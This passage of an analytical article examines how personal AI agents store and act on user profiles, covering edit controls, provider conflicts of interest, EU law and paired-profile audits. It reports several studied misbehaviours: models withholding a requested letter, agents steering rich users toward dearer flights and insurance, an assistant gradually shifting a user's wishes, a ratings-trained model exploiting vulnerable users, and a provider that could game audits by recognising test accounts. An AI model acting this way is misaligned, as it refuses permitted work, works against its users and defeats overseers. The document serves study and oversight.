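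Such a history is sensitive because it keeps things that the user has deleted. Kochar and colleagues would delete records by default once they are no longer needed for the task, but would let users keep an archive that the agent can't use. Such an archive suits a history of edits because an agent with access to old entries might continue to act on them.

After Alice deletes "enjoys fast food", the next update may infer it again from the same orders. Meta's system guards against this by storing users' edits separately from its own inferences and giving the edits precedence until users change them.

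Even so, an interest that a user has removed can return through ordinary recommendations. In a randomised test, Guo and colleagues added a step that also ranked similar content lower. The share of removed interests that reappeared was 11.8% lower on the same day and 24.0% lower after 28 days than with Meta's existing filter alone. These are relative reductions, so some removed interests were still coming back a month later.

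Lasting precedence can also keep outdated entries in place. A user may add a passing interest and then forget about it, and her behaviour alone will never remove the entry. The agent should therefore be able to ask whether an old entry still applies, but should not change it without an answer. Some actions, such as sending a letter, can't be undone once somebody has received it, so they need a check beforehand.

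### Acting without the profile

Sometimes a user wants an answer that her past hasn't influenced. Mike Taylor, a technology consultant, mentioned to a chatbot that he was a British expat, and it later recommended a bar for its "proper pint", though he had moved to the United States partly for the American bars. He now keeps memory off so he knows what shapes the answers. Del Rosario uses separate chatbots for different parts of his life.

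Yang's tests suggest that leaving out the history can make a large difference. In another scenario, an executive who had removed an employee reversed his position after ten rounds of discussion and asked for a letter or an announcement. The six models withheld it in 73 of 270 conversations. When Yang gave five of them the same kinds of request in new conversations, they fulfilled all 130 requests.

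Users can test the profile's effect by asking the same question with and without it. But a session without the profile also lacks useful facts, such as that Del Rosario's children need car seats on a road trip. The company may also still keep the conversation. Kochar and colleagues found that Perplexity kept incognito threads for 24 hours, Gemini kept temporary chats for 72 hours and Claude kept incognito chats for 30 days.

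### Forty edits a week

Each control works better if the user pays attention to it, but her attention is limited. Suppose an agent makes 40 edits a week, of which 3 are consequential. The user reads 10 approval requests carefully and approves the rest unread. Suppose also that a risk detector finds five out of six consequential edits, about the same share as the detector in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, and raises two false alarms a week.

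| Design | What she receives | Consequential edits she reads | When she reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every edit | 40 requests | 0.75 of 3 | Before they take effect |
| Ask by risk | 4.5 requests | 2.5 of 3 | Before they take effect |
| Weekly digest, riskiest first | One list of 40 | About 2.6 of 3 | 3.5 days afterwards, on average |

Asking the user about every edit does worst because the important requests get lost among the others. She would have to read at least 34 of the 40 requests to do better than with the risk detector. With the digest, she finds slightly more bad edits than with the detector, because she has attention left for a few that it didn't flag. But by the time she reads the digest, the agent may have been acting on a bad edit for several days.

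The numbers are invented, and nobody in these studies measured how quickly people stop reading as requests increase. The best design probably combines the last two, so that the agent asks before risky edits and the digest includes five random edits that the detector classified as safe. She would find only about four consequential edits a year this way, but that is enough to show her that the detector misses some.

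The provider still has to define "consequential". Kochar and colleagues suggest sorting an agent's actions by how sensitive the data is, how serious the consequences are and whether anyone can reverse them. For a preference model, "consequential" should also cover any edit that weakens a restriction the user set herself.

Checking edits one at a time will not catch a gradual change like the soothing of Alice, so the digest should also compare today's profile with the one from three months ago. Alice could notice the change if she read, "In March you wanted help avoiding fast food; your profile now lists you as relaxed about it."

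### The design for Alice's instruction

Alice's rule gives the assistant standing permission to refuse her. Such a permission worked well in one case from the public posts that Yang collected. A programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Unlike in the case of the substituted letters, the user had asked for the restriction.

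For Alice, the assistant could store an entry like this:

- **Rule:** refuse when I ask you to order fast food.
- **Reason:** I have health issues, and I know I'll be tempted.
- **Scope:** orders for me only, not for guests.
- **End:** three months from today, unless I renew it.
- **Cancelling:** takes effect three days after I ask.

Before saving the entry, the assistant should check its scope with a few examples, such as a birthday dinner or a salad from a burger restaurant. It should then treat the entry as the user's own edit, which its inferences can't override. If she then asks for a burger on Friday, the assistant treats that as a request, not as evidence that she has changed her mind.

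The provider should also build the rule into the tool that places orders, because a sentence in a profile may have little effect. If the rule were only in her profile, Alice could get around the waiting period by opening a temporary chat that can't read it.

When Alice asks for a burger on Friday evening, the assistant says it won't order one, shows her the rule and offers to start cancelling it. It doesn't send a salad instead or argue with her. If she cancels, the rule ends on Monday evening. On Monday morning the assistant shows her what she wrote and asks whether she wants to keep the rule. If she doesn't reply, the cancellation goes ahead, because the present Alice has the final say.

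A three-day wait stops impulsive orders through the assistant but lets Alice plan a burger for Friday by cancelling the rule on Tuesday. If the wait were seven days, a rule she cancelled on a Friday evening would end the following Friday evening, just when she was likely to want another burger. A short delay is acceptable partly because the rule binds only the assistant. Alice can always phone the restaurant, so she doesn't need an emergency exception, whereas Ines might need one if she suddenly needed her savings.

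A tester can check the design by ordering a burger on a Friday, trying again in a temporary chat, cancelling, and ordering again on Saturday and Tuesday. Only the Tuesday order should go through. The history should show each refusal and the cancellation, and the profile should have no new entry that Alice likes burgers.

The waiting period doesn't protect Alice if the assistant has already soothed her, but the three-month comparison in the digest might make her wonder what had changed. When the rule comes up for renewal, the assistant should also suggest that she talk to her doctor, or someone else who knows why she wrote it, before she decides.

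## Overseeing the provider and keeping outside interests out

Alice and her doctor can judge what one assistant has done to one person, but they can't tell whether it soothes anxious users more than confident ones, because that requires comparing many accounts. Some steering also leaves no trace in the record. If training has taught a model to suggest more expensive products to people who seem well off, that habit is stored in the model's weights, and the user's profile may be entirely accurate without showing it. Somebody has to test the system from outside her account. The provider is best placed to do this, but it may earn money from the steering that the test would find.

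### What the provider gains

Suppose 10 million people each let an agent book one hotel a year, and the agent moves 2% of the bookings to hotels that pay its provider a $20 commission. The provider earns $4 million a year. Each of the 200,000 affected users gets a room that seems reasonable and has no reason to ask which hotel the agent would otherwise have picked.

The provider is supposed to act for the user but gains by doing something else, and advertising creates the same conflict of interest. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which presents an economic model of an assistant funded by subscriptions and advertising, gives the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a product less suited to the user. Better assistance makes the advertising more valuable, so the conflict doesn't disappear as agents improve. The paper also cites an experiment in which people trusted an AI less after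 it disclosed advertising for a product they had asked about. A provider that discloses its advertising may therefore lose users to one that hides it, unless both have to disclose.

Companies funded by advertising are already in this market. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), a simulation study of how sellers adapt to such assistants, cites Meta's September 2026 launch of Muse, a personal agent "built for everyone".

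A provider without advertising still profits when its users stay. Alice may stay subscribed if the assistant soothes her but cancel if it keeps refusing her burgers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) calls engagement targets tied to retention or revenue "the conflict proper". Training for retention can harm users without anyone at the company intending it, because it rewards whatever keeps them subscribed.

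### Dearer flights for richer users

An agent can work against its user even when nobody pays it to. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) call this "adversarial delegation". The personal information that makes an agent useful also lets it act against the person who supplied it. The researchers, at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, to cover every combination of five traits: rich or poor, senior or junior at work, healthy or chronically ill, settled or in upheaval, and living in a high-income or low-income neighbourhood.

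All the users made the same requests, such as one for a flight from Denver to Chicago. The agent searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. Prices were the same for everyone, so a rich user's recommendations could cost more only if the agent picked more expensive options.

Eight of the 13 models did this in every type of decision for which they gave reliable data. The decisions were about flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science. For four of the models, the table shows how much more the average recommendation cost for rich users than for poor ones, first with the whole profile available and then with one part of it blocked.

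| Model | Flight, whole profile | Flight, finances blocked | Flight, job blocked | Monthly insurance, whole profile | Insurance, finances blocked | Insurance, job blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $224 | $284 | −$9 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $197 | $217 | −$3 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $117 | $191 | −$1 | $210 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $122 | −$14 | $171 |

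Blocking the financial data almost closed the gap, but blocking the job data widened it in these four models, perhaps because they then gave more weight to the financial data. Each figure compares only 16 rich profiles with 16 poor ones, so part of the widening may be chance. Even so, users can't rely on a privacy setting that hides their employer to stop this steering.

Blocking the user's financial profile may not help if the agent can read their email. In another set of trials, the agents had no profile but could open an inbox of ten messages. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users and produced no significant gap on their own. With the whole inbox open, the flight gap was $59 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agents could open only two messages, the gap rose to $248 and $175. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of those trials,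 so a limit meant to protect privacy left it with little information other than evidence of the user's wealth.

For flights and insurance, most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to rich users. Compared with the recommendations of agents that knew nothing about the user, recommended flights averaged $85 more for rich users and $51 less for poor ones, while insurance averaged $172 more and $14 less. For doctoral programmes, most of the gap came from a downward shift for poor users.

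A rich traveller may prefer a direct flight in a better seat, so a price gap after a neutral request doesn't prove that the agent harmed anyone. The gap is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, while the difference was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned weighing anything against price. Stating a limit, such as "under $200", worked better than asking for the cheapest flight. It brought the gap close to zero in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

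The users and the lists of options were invented, and the contrast between rich and poor users was stark. One tax email mentioned capital gains of $847,000, and its counterpart mentioned a wage of $31,400. Each trial was a single request, with no long-term memory and no instructions against profiling. Priyanshu and colleagues left out 5 of the 39 combinations of model and decision because the models too often made up options or prices. We therefore can't use the study to estimate how much real users overpay.

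It does show that steering can arise without a commercial motive. The agents didn't change the stored record, but they guessed what the user could afford and acted on that guess without being asked. Steering isn't inevitable, since GPT-5-nano looked up the financial data and still had a flight gap of only $13. But a provider that earns a percentage of each sale would profit from this fault, so fixing it would reduce the provider's income.

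### Sellers who aim at the agent

Sellers can influence an agent without the provider's help, because it reads the same shop pages as people do. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in a simulated grocery store. The study was designed so that, without any nudge, the agents would choose the target product about half the time, and they did. They chose it 92% of the time when the shop had already selected it for them, and 96% of the time when a message indicated that other shoppers preferred it. Setting the models to reason at length lowered the first figure to 86% but raised the second to 98%.

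*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment that compared agents with people. The researchers gave 17 models pairs of similar products and added a line such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product in each pair. Across ten such lines, the nudge raised the chance that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the product by 37 percentage points, compared with 10 points for 30 human participants who saw the same pairs. But by the paper's figures, the nudges moved only eight of the models more than they moved people, and moved the other nine less. The nudges had much larger effects, up to 62 points, when the two products had the same price and rating, but the researchers didn't test people in that condition.

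Users can defend themselves to some extent. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect. But the agents then relied heavily on price and ratings, so the instruction didn't make them balanced. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations, where the company running the assistant instructs it to favour a product. A short request from the user removed that instruction's effect in all 12 models. The request didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products, and it helps only users who suspect sponsorship and know what to ask.

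Other outsiders may tamper directly with the stored preferences, so an overseer should check how the provider protects this data and whether each entry includes its source.

### Loyalty, independence and published rules

Lawyers and trustees hold power over other people's affairs, so the law imposes a fiduciary duty on them, which includes a duty of loyalty. A lawyer may not secretly work for the other side, and a trustee may not profit from the trust without permission. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* applies this duty to developers and points out that a conflict of interest breaches loyalty whether or not it causes harm. Under such a duty, Ines would only have to show that her agent's provider had taken a commission without her informed consent, not that the commission had cost her money.

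The paper also explains why better behaviour from the model isn't enough. A developer that trains an assistant to flatter less may still have the same interest in keeping users engaged when making its next decision. The paper proposes separating the teams responsible for engagement and retention from those that decide how to train and evaluate the model and when to intervene. I think this would help only if managers also stopped judging the second group by retention. A duty of loyalty could in principle cover a false record, a self-serving correction and a change in the user's wishes. But enforcing it depends on somebody discovering the breach, and a company may try to obtain consent through terms that nobody reads.

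Another remedy is to buy an agent from a company that neither sells products nor takes payments from sellers. This removes commissions from the hotel example. It doesn't remove the provider's interest in continued use, protect the agent from sellers' nudges or prevent adversarial delegation, which appeared in models even though nobody was paying for flight sales. An independent agent may also run on a large developer's model. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, note that developers' design choices can make an agent depart from what its user wants. They also cite *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) for evidence that a model update can substantially shift which products agents choose. A user's agent might therefore suddenly start choosing different products without any decision by the company she pays.

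Independent agents also need access to shops. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence so far, the court treated the customer instructing the agent as the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer-fraud law. The ruling helps Comet in this dispute but doesn't require every shop to admit independent agents.

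Companies also publish rules for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis or omission, or to treat revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. It also says Claude shouldn't encourage reliance or engagement that doesn't serve the person. Businesses building on Claude may restrict it, according to the constitution, but may not turn it against their users.

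These rules address the right dangers, including slow influence on what a user wants, but it is hard to know whether the models follow them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest overall effect in the adversarial-delegation study, although recommending a more expensive flight after a neutral request may not break any of Anthropic's rules. A company can also rewrite its own rules. The rules are useful to outsiders mainly because they turn vague expectations into promises that an auditor can test.

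### What EU law reaches

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Several conditions must hold together:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Effect on the decision.** They materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, and the person decides something they wouldn't otherwise have decided.
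- **Harm.** This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a provider can't defend itself just by denying that it meant to distort anyone's behaviour. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Alice's assistant might fall under the general ban if it hid the risks of her diet and her health suffered. Lawyers could still argue over whether a habit learned in training is "purposefully" manipulative. Overpaying for a flight by $100 would probably not count as significant harm.

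Data-protection law gives a user rights over the record an agent keeps about her. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, she can ask for a copy of her personal data, the purposes for which the company uses it and, where she didn't supply it herself, its source. She can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. For some fully automated decisions, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. These rights let Ines find and correct an entry that says she is 55. They help Alice less, because "enjoys fast food" is accurate by the time she reads it. They also don't entitle either of them to see how the agent treats other people, which they would need to know to detect steering by wealth.

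On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the existing directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for online markets. Article 26 would make consumers choose, when they first use a buying agent, whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts, or none. If the provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the user's confirmation, even if the user had chosen to confirm none, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report on the proposal.

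The clause would expose the hotel commission in the earlier example, but it has gaps. CIOtrends reports lawyers' doubts about whether a commission the seller pays only after a sale counts as payment for "proposing" the contract, and whether a shop's own agent has a conflict of interest with the shop. The proposal also gives independent agents no general right to enter shops' websites. William Fry notes that Article 26 excludes financial services. EU consumer law normally counts insurance and personal pensions as financial services, so the clause probably wouldn't cover Ines's pension agent. And because the clause applies only when there are payments or conflicts of interest, it wouldn't cover adversarial delegation in an agent whose provider had neither.

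EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal's ban on personalised pricing covers only minors and vulnerable consumers, and only when the trader knows their status with reasonable certainty and harm is reasonably likely. The ban probably wouldn't apply to an agent that changes which flights it recommends while the prices stay the same. But the proposal also contains a general ban on online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases where it enforces the rules itself.

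As of December 2026, none of this is law. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after entering into force. Until then, the old directive continues to apply. Jones Day reported on 25 November, in *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), that there was no timetable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open how well it would protect people who use AI agents.

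| Law | Changes to the stored record | Acting on a corrected version of it | Changing what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on manipulation | Not directly | Only if manipulation or deception leads to a seriously harmful decision | Only if the change distorts a decision and serious harm is likely |
| Data-protection rights | Yes, through access and correction | Partly, through access to the data and, for some decisions, to the logic | Hardly, because the new preference is accurate data |
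| Digital Fairness Act, proposed | Not directly | Partly, through confirmation of contracts and disclosure of payments and conflicts | Partly, through limits on manipulative and addictive design |

### An audit with paired profiles

Disclosure rules and duties of loyalty need somebody who can find out whether a provider is keeping them. The method of Priyanshu and colleagues can serve as a template for an audit. Suppose an auditor suspects that an agent like Ines's recommends worse pension funds to people who don't pay attention. Earlier experiments with simulated users make this plausible, since a model trained on ratings learned to single out the 2% of users it could exploit. The auditor could proceed as follows:

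1. **Set the tolerance.** Before testing, the auditor publishes the outcome to be measured, here the yearly fee of the recommended fund, and the largest acceptable gap, here 0.05 percentage points.
2. **Build the pairs.** The auditor writes 400 pairs of profiles. Age, savings and attitude to risk differ from pair to pair. Within a pair, the only difference is that one person reads every statement and the other never opens them.
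3. **Make identical requests.** Each profile asks the public version of the agent, in a fresh account, for the cheapest suitable fund with 30% in stocks. The auditor also sends the request from accounts with no profile.
4. **Measure the noise.** The auditor repeats some requests with the same profile to see how much the answers vary.
5. **Compare the results with the money.** The provider hands over what it earns from each fund, and the auditor checks whether the recommendations lean towards the funds that pay it.

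The results might look like this:

| | Reads statements | Never opens them | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly fee | 0.42% | 0.55% | 0.43% |
| Recommended funds that pay the provider | 40% | 65% | 41% |

The gap in fees is 0.13 percentage points. If its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.17, the whole interval lies above the tolerance and the agent fails. The accounts with no profile show that the agent is treating inattentive users worse, rather than giving attentive users a discount. On savings of $200,000, the gap costs $260 a year, which someone who never opens her statements is unlikely to notice.

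The second row shows that the fault earns the provider money, but the money may not have caused it. Funds that pay commissions may charge more, and the agent may favour expensive funds for some other reason. To check, the auditor can take two nearly identical funds and, in a test copy of the system, swap which of them pays the provider. If the agent's recommendations change to match, information about payments is reaching it. If they don't, the payments may still have influenced earlier training, so the auditor should also ask what the provider rewarded during training.

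The comparison with revenue also reveals a fault that paired profiles miss. If the agent pushed everyone equally towards funds that pay the provider, the two groups would show no gap. The auditor would instead have to notice that 65% of recommendations are for funds that pay the provider, although only 30% of the suitable funds do.

An auditor who tests 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false alarm even if the agent is fair. Auditors should therefore correct for the number of comparisons they make, as Priyanshu and colleagues did. Their blocking experiment also implies that auditors should test what the agent recommends as well as confirm that the provider has hidden a sensitive field, because the agent may infer the same fact from other information.

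A provider could pass an audit by recognising the test accounts and treating them well. Unannounced tests from accounts that look like ordinary ones make this harder. The auditor also needs the right to publish a bad result and a fee that doesn't depend on the result.

Paired profiles show how an agent treats different people at one moment, but not whether it changes a person over a year. Testing for that change requires a randomised trial. The provider will usually have to run the trial because it controls who gets the agent, but the auditor can check the raw results.

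### Whose values the overseer applies

Outside overseers can impose their own values. An auditor who fails an agent for showing better seats to rich travellers assumes that wealth shouldn't affect the recommendation, and some rich travellers would disagree. A regulator who decides what counts as manipulation might forbid religious or political persuasion that users welcome. An authority that could order changes to every agent in a country would have more power over people's preferences than any single provider.

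This danger is a good reason to limit what overseers may judge. They can ask whether the agent did what its user requested, whether it told the user about any departure from the request, and whether anyone else profited. When a user asks for the cheapest flight, an auditor can check whether the agent complied without judging how rich people ought to travel. When the request is neutral, the auditor can report the gap without failing the agent. The provider can then ask users whether it may take their income into account, and those who agree have authorised the gap.

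Auditors still make value judgements when they choose which traits to test and how large a gap in treatment to tolerate. An auditor who tests for income but never for religion has decided which kind of unequal treatment to look for. Publishing these choices and letting consumer groups commission their own audits would keep one body from making them alone. Without oversight, the provider's values would still influence users, because the provider has already chosen what to reward in training.

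The objection is strongest when a user wants something that looks like manipulation. For example, a runner might ask her agent to frighten her into training. A regulator who banned frightening messages would be overruling her. An overseer could instead check that she asked for the method, knew what it involved and can stop it at any time.
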